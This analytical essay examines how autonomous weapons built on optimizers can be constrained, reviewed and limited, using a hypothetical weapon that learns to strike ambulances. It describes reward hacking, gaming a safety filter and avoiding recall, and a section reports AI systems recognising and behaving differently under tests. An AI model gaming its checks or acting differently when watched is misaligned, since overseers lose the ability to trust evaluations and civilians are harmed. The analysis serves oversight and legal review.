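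*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to each attack, so 495 lawful missions do not make up for five unlawful ones. A tolerance is easier to defend if it covers only honest mistakes, such as taking an ambulance for a launcher vehicle. But the formula counts mistakes and deliberate attacks alike, so the weapon can use a tolerance meant for mistakes to make deliberate attacks. Makers who want to tolerate only mistakes need one limit for mistakes and another, set at zero, for attacks on vehicles the weapon has recognised as ambulances.

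*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out stricter versions of the formula. One limits the probability that a run contains any violation. Further violations in the same run don't count, so the constraint gives a weapon that has hit one ambulance no reason to avoid hitting another. Another version requires the total cost to stay within the limit in every possible run. If that limit is zero, the result is a true prohibition within the model, but it may not hold outside it. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a system can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data.

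Some researchers write the prohibition in logic instead of counting costs. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, imagine a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital through gusty wind and should keep away from a playground. They leave its reward unchanged and add an obligation, for example to avoid the playground in at least 75% of possible runs. The obligation includes a percentage because the wind may make it impossible to avoid the playground in every run.

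*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) presents a way to train under such an obligation. The algorithm starts from a policy that complies and improves it one situation at a time, considering only actions that keep the probability of compliance high enough. It can get stuck on a plan that complies but is not the best available. In the harder of the paper's tests, it found the best compliant plan in at most 42 of 100 runs. This is the right way for a weapon to fail, because it makes the mission less effective rather than putting ambulances at risk. But the test models had only four and six situations, and a real operation has far more.

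### Blocking the action

A filter checks what the system is about to do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put one. The filter can remove forbidden actions from the list before the system chooses, or replace a forbidden choice after the system makes it. If the filter blocks attacks on ambulances, the ambulance weapon can no longer carry out the 11-hour plan, however much an hour is worth.

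The best-known design of this kind for weapons is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin developed in the late 2000s. It sat between a robot's control software and its weapons and checked each proposed attack against a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement. In one simulation, a drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral and its controller ordered an attack. The governor blocked it because the soldiers were in a cemetery, which counted as a cultural landmark. Operators could switch some rules on or off for a mission, but two people had to approve any change to the rules that encoded the law of war.

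Nallur (2020) notes in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that a system that satisfies such constraints is mathematically certain never to reach the forbidden state. A governor can also report which constraint stopped an attack. But its designers have to choose the rules in advance, and Nallur expects rule-based systems to cope badly with situations nobody anticipated. For example, a rule against attacking ambulances would not have stopped the weapon from destroying the road the ambulances use.

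The certainty also depends on whether the filter receives correct information. Arkin assumed that robots would eventually be able to tell lawful targets from others accurately. A filter would have worked in the ambulance case because the weapon recognised the ambulances, but it would not have protected an ambulance that the weapon misidentified as a lorry.

Some shields limit the probability of a violation instead of ruling it out. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains systems behind shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Anyone assessing a shielded weapon therefore needs to know what probability of a violation its shield allows.

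### What a weapon learns behind a filter

A system that trains behind a filter may never learn to avoid what the filter blocks. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained simulated robots to cross a shared space while a filter corrected any movement that would have caused a collision. When they removed the filter from robots trained with a standard method, collisions occurred in 98.3% of test runs. During training, the filter had replaced these robots' dangerous proposals with safe movements, and the learning method had credited the proposals with the good results the safe movements produced.

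An earlier experiment with a two-player snake game found a smaller effect. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents each played 1,000 games without a shield. An agent that had also trained without one won 870 games, while an agent that had trained with one won 698. Subtracting points for each blocked action during training raised the second figure to 776. When they played with the shield on, all the agents won more than 900 games.

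This matters less if the filter always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a system can train without regard to safety and still end up with the best safe policy, provided the filter stops every violation and restricts nothing else. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise describes using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, so that the system learns to work with it.

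No filter will recognise every ambulance, though. When the filter misses one, the weapon's response depends on what it has learned, and a weapon that never learned to leave ambulances alone will fire on it.

Makers can reduce this danger by teaching the weapon the rule as well as enforcing it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) subtracts points in proportion to how much the filter has to correct an action. This brings back a penalty, but less depends on it, because the filter blocks the action however many points it would have earned. Gadipudi and colleagues instead trained their robots only on the safe movements they carried out, and had them copy the filter's answers in invented near-collisions. Robots that sensed only their surroundings then had no collisions in 1,800 test runs without a filter. Their method needs a filter that gives the right answer in the invented situations, which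 is much easier for the distance between two robots than for the legal status of a vehicle.

### Limits that an optimizer can get round

A filter acts on sensor data, so it constrains a proxy, and an optimizer can game it as it can game a reward. Suppose the filter recognises 99% of ambulances in clear air but only 80% in smoke. Each ambulance it misses gives the weapon a chance at the four extra hours, so the average gain per ambulance is 0.04 hours in clear air and 0.8 hours in smoke. The weapon therefore gains by waiting for smoke if the wait loses less than about 46 minutes of silence. Its own first strike may produce the smoke. The filter still blocks strikes on every ambulance it recognises, but the weapon has learned to attack when the filter recognises fewer of them.

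As with the misidentified trucks, the makers can remove this incentive in a simulator, here by forbidding attacks on all actual ambulances, even those the filter would miss. They can also keep the filter on in the field.

Osei's proposed guarantee has a similar weakness. In the cleaning task, the sensor's score equals the dirt delivered plus the number of tricks, so a cap on tricks guarantees real cleaning. The equation holds because covering dirt and failing to deliver it are the only tricks the grid allows. If the robot could also block the sensor, doing so could raise the score without counting toward the cap.

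### Distinction and proportionality

Distinction resembles a prohibition with uncertain facts, so the engineer must decide how sure the weapon has to be about what it sees. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, notes that building ethics into a reward tends to fit the view that only consequences make an action right or wrong. Her example is a delivery robot on a narrow bridge. A shield can stop the robot from pushing people into the water, but the robot has to learn to rescue someone who has fallen in. Similarly, a weapon's filter can block an attack, but it can't make the weapon look for a safer way to carry it out, as the duty to take precautions may require.

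Proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, so it seems better suited to a score. But the two have no common unit, and the law sets no exchange rate between them. A cap of three expected civilian deaths per strike avoids this problem by ignoring military advantage, which makes it a proxy for the legal test. It would allow three expected deaths to destroy one supply lorry but forbid four to stop a missile aimed at a city. An optimizer could also satisfy the cap by splitting an attack with six expected deaths into two strikes with three each.

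Arkin's governor did include military advantage. A table set the collateral damage allowed at each of five levels of military necessity, from none at the lowest to "high" at the highest. In a second simulation, a convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a point of attack that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. The values in the table were hypothetical, and someone still had to decide how necessary the attack was. Nallur concluded that no known governor could make the inferences needed to judge proportionality.

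A more recent model shows how easily such a number can go wrong. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a planning cell in which a person and an AI system assess proportionality together and produce a score. In the model, military advantage depends partly on how much authority people have delegated to the machine. The legal test does not include this factor, and giving a computer more say in planning an attack does not increase the military advantage the attack brings.

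There is still a case for encoding some limit. If the objective leaves out civilians, the weapon gives their deaths no weight. A written cap also works when the weapon has lost contact with its commander, and other people can check it and object before anyone is hurt.

The case for leaving the judgment to a person is that the facts change quickly. The advantage of destroying a bridge may disappear once the enemy has crossed it, and whoever set the cap months earlier could not have known that. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) holds that the weighing must take account of the current situation and will usually involve human control. Planners may also come to treat a cap as an allowance and stop looking for a less harmful option once they are under it.

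Much depends on whether the person has the time and information to judge. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that US policy requires designs that let commanders exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, but also that a weapon may act faster than a commander can intervene. An officer with ten seconds per strike will probably apply a rule of thumb, which is in effect an unwritten cap. The two approaches are compatible if the cap only forbids strikes above it and every strike below it still needs a person's judgment. That person may have to make the judgment before activating the weapon.

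### What each design records about its authors

A penalty is a record of how much gain somebody allowed to outweigh a violation. If the ambulance weapon's files show a penalty of 3 points and a reward of one point per hour of silence, its makers accepted, knowingly or not, that more than three hours of silence were worth an attack on ambulances. They might reply that they found the number by trial and error, but Ramirez and colleagues warn that lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning even though it relaxes the requirement.

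A stated limit is harder to relax unnoticed, because others can test whether the weapon stays within it. But a limit of 0.01 means that somebody wrote down an acceptable number of attacks on ambulances, and that person will have to explain whether the number was meant to cover anything besides mistakes.

A filter's rules show what its authors thought to forbid. If the filter keeps a log, the log also shows which attacks it blocked. Makers who read that it blocked attacks on ambulances in hundreds of simulated missions can't later say they had no reason to suspect a problem with the weapon's objective.

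In the original ambulance case, the objective did not mention ambulances, so the penalty for attacking them was zero, though nobody chose that value. The planners who doubled the value of a silent hour but left the penalty at 5 points also weakened the penalty without choosing to. Two and a half silent hours were then enough to offset attacking ambulances, instead of five.

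## Reviewing the weapon before it is fielded

Makers can write legal limits into a weapon and still be wrong about what it has learned to do. A weapons review lets someone else check for such mistakes before the weapon reaches a unit. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

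The Protocol does not prescribe a procedure. Typically, a procurement office refers the weapon to military lawyers, ideally while engineers can still change the design. The lawyers collect test results and a description of the weapon and its intended use. They ask whether a treaty bans it outright, as one bans blinding lasers, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. They then approve it, with or without restrictions, or reject it. In Britain, serving military lawyers do this work, while Sweden has a delegation that also includes doctors and weapons engineers. The United States has never ratified the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s.

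About 175 states are parties to the Protocol, but researchers have usually counted only around 20 with a known standing review procedure. Others may review weapons without announcing it. No outside body checks the results, and states do not have to publish them.

### When the weapon works out its own method

In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross explained that reviewers judge a weapon by the normal use they expect at the time of the review and need not foresee every misuse. This works well for a rifle. Reviewers can measure how accurately it fires and what its bullets do to a body. They don't ask whom soldiers will shoot with it, because each soldier has to obey the law when firing.

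The makers of the ambulance weapon would describe its normal use as strikes on launchers, and a lawyer who read only that description would approve the weapon. The attack on the ambulances results from training, so no description written beforehand mentions it. The commander orders 12 hours of silence and activates the weapon according to its manual, so the attack is part of normal use and the lawyer cannot dismiss it as misuse.

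Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons. A tactic that a system has learned can therefore be a new method that needs review, even if it uses a decades-old missile. To review the tactic, the lawyers need to see what the trained system does.

Reviewers may still miss the ambulance plan, because it appears in a test only if the first strike succeeds, medics respond and replacement crews are close enough to be frightened off. If it does appear, testers who measure effectiveness will record it as a success, because it produces more silence than they had hoped for.

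### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, contains some of the most detailed public rules on reviewing these weapons. It does not ban them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses. The directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it covers weapons that need no operator once activated. That is looser than a Pentagon official's June 2026 statement that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, as reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

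A weapon like the one in the ambulance case would need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they verify, among other things, that the way the weapon selects targets accounts for risks to non-targets and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. They also check that it is designed to stop or get its operator's input if it can't finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended.

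Before the weapon is fielded, the officials need a completed legal review, realistic test results and a system for monitoring it in use. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in later operations. This requirement implies that testing will miss some unintended behaviour.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior approval, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior approvals for other weapons. The waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

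The directive requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which describes the ambulance plan well, but it does not explain how to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The strike on the ambulances clearly qualifies. It is less obvious whether the weapon also failed, because the directive, like UNIDIR, defines failure partly by what a system was "intended or designed" to do. But the glossary adds that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. A tester who follows that sentence has to count the ambulance strikes even if every component worked, and someone then has to decide what level is acceptable.

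On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable and steerable, among other qualities. It defines reliability as performing as required without failure, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's behaviour to pursue given objectives. The ambulance weapon could meet both requirements, since it dependably pursued the objective its makers gave it. It would fail the memorandum's separate requirement that systems operate within the law.

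*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the update should cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons. The directive defines autonomy by what a system does, but CSIS says people still apply the term mainly to the drone or missile. If optimizing software plans the attack on the ambulances and sends the coordinates to ordinary missiles, a review of the missiles will find nothing wrong.

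### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose testers run the ambulance weapon 3,000 times in simulation and it never attacks anything unlawful. Its true rate of unlawful attacks could still be above zero. If the rate is p per mission and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance:

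(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 3,000 trials, the upper bound is one unlawful attack in 1,000 missions. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials alone cannot show that. A weapon that attacks ambulances once in 5,000 missions would still complete all 3,000 trials without attacking one 55% of the time. Testers would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million, and they could run that many only in a simulator.

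The calculation assumes that the system does not change, that the trials are independent and represent the missions it will fly, and that testers recognise an unlawful attack when they see one. The table shows how much the same 3,000 clean trials prove when some of these assumptions fail.

| What the testers did | Unlawful attacks still possible in 5,000 missions |
|---|---|
| Ran 3,000 independent, representative trials and noticed every unlawful attack | 5 |
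| Would have noticed only half of the unlawful attacks | 10 |
| Included medics in 10% of trials, though half of real missions involve them | 25 |
| Ran 30 scenarios 100 times each, with the same result every time | About 500 |

In the third row, only 300 trials included medics, so the bound for missions with medics is 1%. Medics are present in 2,500 of the 5,000 missions. In the last row, the testers effectively have 30 trials, because repeating a scenario adds no information if the weapon always does the same thing in it.

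Real missions also differ from random trials because enemies choose the conditions. In a letter about the planned update, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries could deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Enemies could then create, every day, a situation that came up once in 10,000 random trials.

The assumption that the system is frozen fails whenever the weapon learns in the field or its makers retrain it. Strictly speaking, the old trials were then of a different weapon. Most of the evidence still holds if engineers change only the operator's display. But if they change the value assigned to a silent hour and retrain the weapon, it may have learned a new plan, and the count of clean trials restarts at zero.

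A reviewer has to ask how many versions of a weapon the manufacturer tested and how each performed, including those that failed, because the submitted version may have passed by chance. Suppose a manufacturer trains 20 versions, each of which would attack ambulances in 1% of missions, and gives each version 300 trials. A single version has about a 5% chance of completing its trials without attacking an ambulance, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 63%. If the manufacturer submits only that version's results, the reviewer sees a perfect record for a weapon that would still attack ambulances in 1% of missions.

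### Searching for the unlawful plan

Random trials are a poor way to find a plan that the weapon rarely chooses. If it attacks ambulances only when smoke hides them from its filter, and this happens in one mission in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 random trials for a 95% chance of seeing such an attack at least once. Testers who suspect that smoke could cause a failure can include it in the first trial.

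Reviewers can also use an optimizer to find problems. They can keep the trained weapon fixed and search for situations in which it does something unlawful, varying the weather, the timing of the ambulances and the enemy's reactions. They can also test the objective separately from the trained weapon, by searching for plans that score well but break a rule from the list of forbidden methods. This second search can turn up unlawful plans that the current version has not learned but a retrained one might.

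In the ambulance case, the second search would need only two conditions: at least 7 silent hours and at least one strike on a protected vehicle. It would soon find the 11-hour plan. But if a search finds nothing, the reviewers can't put a number on the remaining risk, because the trials were not drawn at random and so the 3/n formula does not apply. The search also finds only violations that the reviewers have programmed it to detect. A review therefore needs random trials as well.

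Inspecting the strategies that the weapon has learned is slower but can reveal violations that nobody listed. Reviewers can start with results that are better than expected. An officer who knows air defence would expect strikes on all the launchers to silence the battery for about 7 hours. If the tests show 11 hours, someone has to explain the extra four, and the recordings will show burning ambulances. Asking why a result is so good would also expose the plan to destroy the road. However, nobody can watch thousands of recordings closely, and a weapon that silences the battery for the expected 7 hours by unlawful means would not attract attention.

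Staged fielding tests the weapon in real conditions, starting with a few supervised missions and adding more as the record stays clean. Evidence builds slowly, and after 30 clean missions the upper bound on the violation rate is still about 10%. These trials are also attacks on real people, so a violation found this way has already caused harm. A safer first stage is to let the weapon choose targets during an operation without firing. This would show whether it mistakes civilian trucks for military ones. It would not reveal the ambulance plan, because without a first strike there are no wounded gunners for the ambulances to collect.

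After fielding, Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if the weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. It does not mention the objective, so officials might treat a new value for a silent hour as a change to the algorithms or as a routine setting. They could avoid this dispute by writing the objective, with its numbers, into the approval. The directive also requires testers to check, even after smaller software changes, that critical safety features have not degraded. If nobody has listed "does not attack ambulances" as a safety feature, that check may miss a change that leads the weapon to attack one.

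### Systems that recognise a test

All these methods assume that the weapon will behave in war as it does in tests. Some language models, however, can tell when someone is evaluating them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues searched the text produced by the models they studied for remarks about being in a test. Such remarks were very rare, though Gemini 2.5 Pro made one as it sorted a user's emails. The researchers treat their count as a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and most of the companies that make the models show little or none of the models' reasoning.

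The same paper cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal workings of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to say it was being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave when researchers gave it an opportunity, so some of its good behaviour had apparently depended on recognising the test.

This evidence applies most directly to a language model that plans attacks. Such a model reads orders and reports, and those from an exercise may differ obviously from those in a war, for example by using invented place names. Most weapon software doesn't read text, and a controller that steers a missile has no concept of an evaluation. Even so, such a system can learn to behave differently in tests if doing so helps it pass them.

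The computer scientist Charles Ofria found that digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, could evolve to pass a test while keeping the trait it was meant to remove. He wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The population still sped up, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and stop copying themselves there. When Ofria changed the inputs to match those of their usual environment, the organisms began to copy themselves quickly only at random times, so some passed by luck. Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe the case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020).

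The original ambulance weapon would follow its plan during a review, because its makers rewarded the plan in the simulator and nothing has taught it to behave differently in a test. But the tests can become misleading if the makers also use them to correct the weapon. If they retrain it each time it attacks an ambulance in a test, and every test uses the same simulated terrain, it may learn to spare ambulances only on that terrain. Reviewers can guard against this by keeping some tests secret from the makers and by using sensor recordings from real operations.

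### Whether states will do this work

The legal scholars Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders argue in *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) that reviews can address many of the concerns about these weapons, provided that states adapt the reviews. If a weapon takes over decisions that soldiers used to make, reviewers have to test whether it can make them within the law. To do this, they have to work with engineers from the design stage and review the weapon again as it changes.

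The ambulance case partly supports them. A competent review would probably have found the plan in the simulator, but not if the simulator had left out medics or the weapon had kept learning in the field.

More serious doubts concern the states that would have to carry out such reviews, since most have no known procedure and those that do rarely let outsiders see the results. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews under Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and accountability problems. In an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz note that the June 2026 memorandum leaves accountability for military AI within the chain of command and gives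 outside regulators no role.

Testing on this scale also takes money and time. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut its operational test office by two-thirds. The White House memorandum seeks fewer barriers to rapid deployment, but it also calls for rigorous testing, standard test methods and plans for an AI test range. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he is not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The military's interest in reliability offers some protection against weapons that malfunction, but little against a weapon that reliably silences batteries by attacking ambulances.

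A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the directive's reviews into law and require weapons to record the data and logic behind their target selection. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which reviewers could use to learn what weapons did outside the simulator. Liang reports that the House version is less specific and that the Senate text's prospects are uncertain.

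### What a passed review gives the deployer

A commander has neither the time nor the equipment to run thousands of trials, so she has to rely on the people who did. If competent reviewers have examined the weapon, she has good reason to expect it to behave as it did in their tests, but only if she uses the same version with the same objective in similar conditions. Directive 3000.09 likewise requires US commanders to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval.

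She can also learn from the review what the reviewers did not establish. Suppose the report on the ambulance weapon records 3,000 clean trials and adds that none of them included medics. She then knows that the clean record is no evidence about how the weapon treats ambulances. If she sends it against a battery with a field hospital nearby, she can't use the pass to show that she had no reason to expect trouble. But she may receive only a certificate stating that the weapon passed. In that case, the reviewers knew that the trials had not included medics, and so did anyone who read the full report and left that line out of the certificate, but she did not.

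## Limiting where, when and against what the weapon may act

A commander who receives only a certificate cannot tell how the weapon responds to medics, but she still decides where, when and against what it may act. These limits, which form the weapon's operating envelope, are mainly the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. She can also restrict its use to places where no civilians are present and require that someone be able to recall it.

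### What each setting prevents

The table applies one example of each setting to the ambulance case.

| Setting | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Target types: launchers only | Deliberate attacks on ambulances or on the road they use | Strikes on ambulances it mistakes for launchers, or on a launcher with medics beside it |
| Area: 10 square kilometres around the battery | Attacks on a hospital or a crew depot elsewhere | Any attack inside the area |
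| Duration: two hours from activation | Attacks on people who arrive later | Attacks on ambulances that arrive in time |
| Number of attacks: four | A long series of unlawful strikes | Up to four of them |
| Civilians: none present at activation | Harm to residents | Harm to civilians who arrive later, and to military medics, who are not civilians |
| Recall: an operator can stop the weapon | Further strikes once somebody notices the first | The first strike, and any strike while the radio link is down |

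The effect of a time limit depends on its length and when it starts. Suppose the first ambulances need at least 30 minutes to reach the battery after the weapon's first shot. A weapon that switches itself off 20 minutes after that shot cannot attack them or wait for them to stop beside a launcher it has spared. A limit of two hours from activation would prevent neither, because the weapon could strike early and use the remaining time.

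Under a cap on attacks, each unlawful attack uses up one that the weapon could have made on a lawful target, but the cap doesn't rule out the unlawful plan. If the battery has four launchers and the weapon may attack four times, hitting an ambulance means leaving one launcher intact. The weapon will still hit the ambulance if destroying it and three launchers keeps the battery silent for 9 hours, while destroying all four launchers keeps it silent for only 7.

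Recall works only if a person notices the problem in time and judges it correctly. If the weapon loses points in training when it is recalled, it will also learn to favour plans that finish before the operator can react. People make mistakes under pressure. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former US deputy defense secretary Robert Work, attributes the shootdown to the ship's commanders being overloaded.

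Tight limits on a weapon's place, time or targets can make up for looser limits on the others. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo without human approval when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. Work considers the risk of hitting anything else extremely low, because the mine did not attack surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

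### Sixty ambulances or one

The number of ambulances a weapon can expect to meet by chance is the rate at which they appear, multiplied by the area and the time. Suppose they appear at a rate of 0.05 per square kilometre per hour. A weapon that roams 100 square kilometres for 12 hours meets

0.05 × 100 × 12 = 60,

while one that may search only 10 square kilometres for 2 hours meets

0.05 × 10 × 2 = 1.

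If the ambulances appear independently of one another, the second weapon meets none at all in about 37% of missions.

If a weapon simply misidentifies some targets, narrowing its envelope reduces mistaken strikes in proportion to the number of ambulances inside. A weapon that mistakes 5% of ambulances for launchers would make about three mistaken strikes per mission in the wide envelope and about one every 20 missions in the narrow one. But an optimizer's own actions can bring targets into its envelope. The ambulance weapon strikes the launchers, which brings ambulances to the battery, and then attacks them. If two ambulances respond, the weapon strikes both in either envelope.

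| Per mission | 100 km² for 12 hours | 10 km² for 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances met by chance | 60 | 1 |
| Strikes by a weapon that mistakes 5% of them for launchers | 3 | 0.05 |
| Strikes by a weapon that attacks the two responding to its first strike | 2 | 2 |

Drawing the small area around the battery doesn't help, since that is where the ambulances will go.

Limits on area and duration mainly reduce how many situations the weapon encounters. They stop a learned plan only if they remove a step that the plan needs, as the 20-minute cut-off does. Limits on target types restrict what the weapon may do in any situation. They can rule out the plan itself, but they don't protect an ambulance that the weapon has classified as a launcher. A commander who doesn't know whether her weapon has learned such a plan or misclassifies targets needs both kinds of limit.

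### The Red Cross position and the UN draft

In May 2021 the ICRC called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to a report from the RCRC Conference (2022), a meeting of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement. It wanted states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For all others, ICRC (2022) proposes limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also suggests using them only where there are no civilians, and requiring human supervisors who can step in and switch the weapon off.

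The ambulance weapon might fall under the first prohibition, because its users could not predict its method. Its makers might answer that they could predict the silent hours well. Limiting the weapon to targets that are military by nature would leave less to argue about. Other targets can become civilian again before the weapon strikes, as in the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to normal service.

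Governments had already accepted some of this in principle. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN expert group's 2023 report said that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. The group's December 2025 draft added a limit on the number of attacks and a defined perimeter. It also said that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly, for instance by learning during the operation, without human intervention.

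The draft introduced these measures with "should" and gave no figures, so one state might have let a weapon operate for 20 minutes and another for 20 days, provided each thought it could adequately anticipate and control the effects. The draft would also have allowed a weapon that nobody could recall if it deactivated itself.

The group adopted its final text on 4 September 2026. Some countries expressed regrets about it at a meeting the following week, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. France said the text lacked, among other things, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

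### Positions at the November 2026 conference

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Seven of them, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, had proposed negotiating a treaty, with a draft due in 2027. Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who chaired the responsible committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiation a year for two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

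Most states wanted binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Austria argued that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. South Africa said that after more than a decade of deliberation, the conference should provide a clear mandate to negotiate. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument, but was open to combining binding and non-binding parts.

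The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, arguing that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The US preferred guidelines and proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions, that these weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Turkey, which also opposes a binding instrument, said for the record that the group's references to control do not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. India was less categorical, wanting more time for deliberation and warning against stigmatizing new technologies or impeding legitimate research.

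Britain, France and Germany looked for a middle way and proposed negotiating an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be binding.

The argument that existing law is sufficient is strongest where that law is specific. It already forbids the strike on the ambulances, and a treaty would not make that strike any more unlawful. But existing law doesn't specify how many square kilometres or hours are too many. Neither would a treaty worded like the December draft, so its supporters would gain less certainty from it than they hope. A rule that allowed attacks only on objects military by nature would be firmer, because a reviewer could check compliance before anyone used the weapon.

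The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night from the standpoint of Lex International, a pro-treaty advocacy group. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the prohibitions. By 3.30, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been deleted.

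States agreed to keep working on an instrument until 2028, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though she conceded that it could be viewed positively or negatively, according to ABC News. Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed it as a step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). For now, national policy and the commander determine where, when and against what a weapon may act, within the general rules of humanitarian law.

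### What a narrow envelope costs

Armed forces have a serious objection to tight limits. They want an optimizer because it adapts to situations its makers didn't plan for, and each limit reduces that ability. Moving targets make the problem worse because the area they could be in grows after launch. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, searched the area its target could have reached since launch. A ship with a top speed of 55 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within about 2,400 square kilometres after half an hour and about 9,500 after an hour. If the commander allows the missile to search only a tenth of that area, it will often find nothing.

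In the years after the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System to find missile launchers that fired and then moved to a new hiding place. It could search about 160 square kilometres and attack whatever matched its library of approved targets. At the ambulance rate in the example above, it would have passed eight ambulances an hour. It did well in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Work explains that officials worried about unintended attacks, especially as the search area or duration grew. A data link to an operator could have reduced that worry, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something to attack.

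Supporters of tight limits can cite air defence systems, which are useful even though their settings are narrow. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have had automatic modes since the 1980s, for raids too large for human operators to handle. They defend a known place against incoming aircraft and missiles, and their crews can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. However, air defence depends more on speed than on new methods, and the targets come to the weapon. A weapon that has to search for hidden launchers loses more of its usefulness when its area is made smaller.

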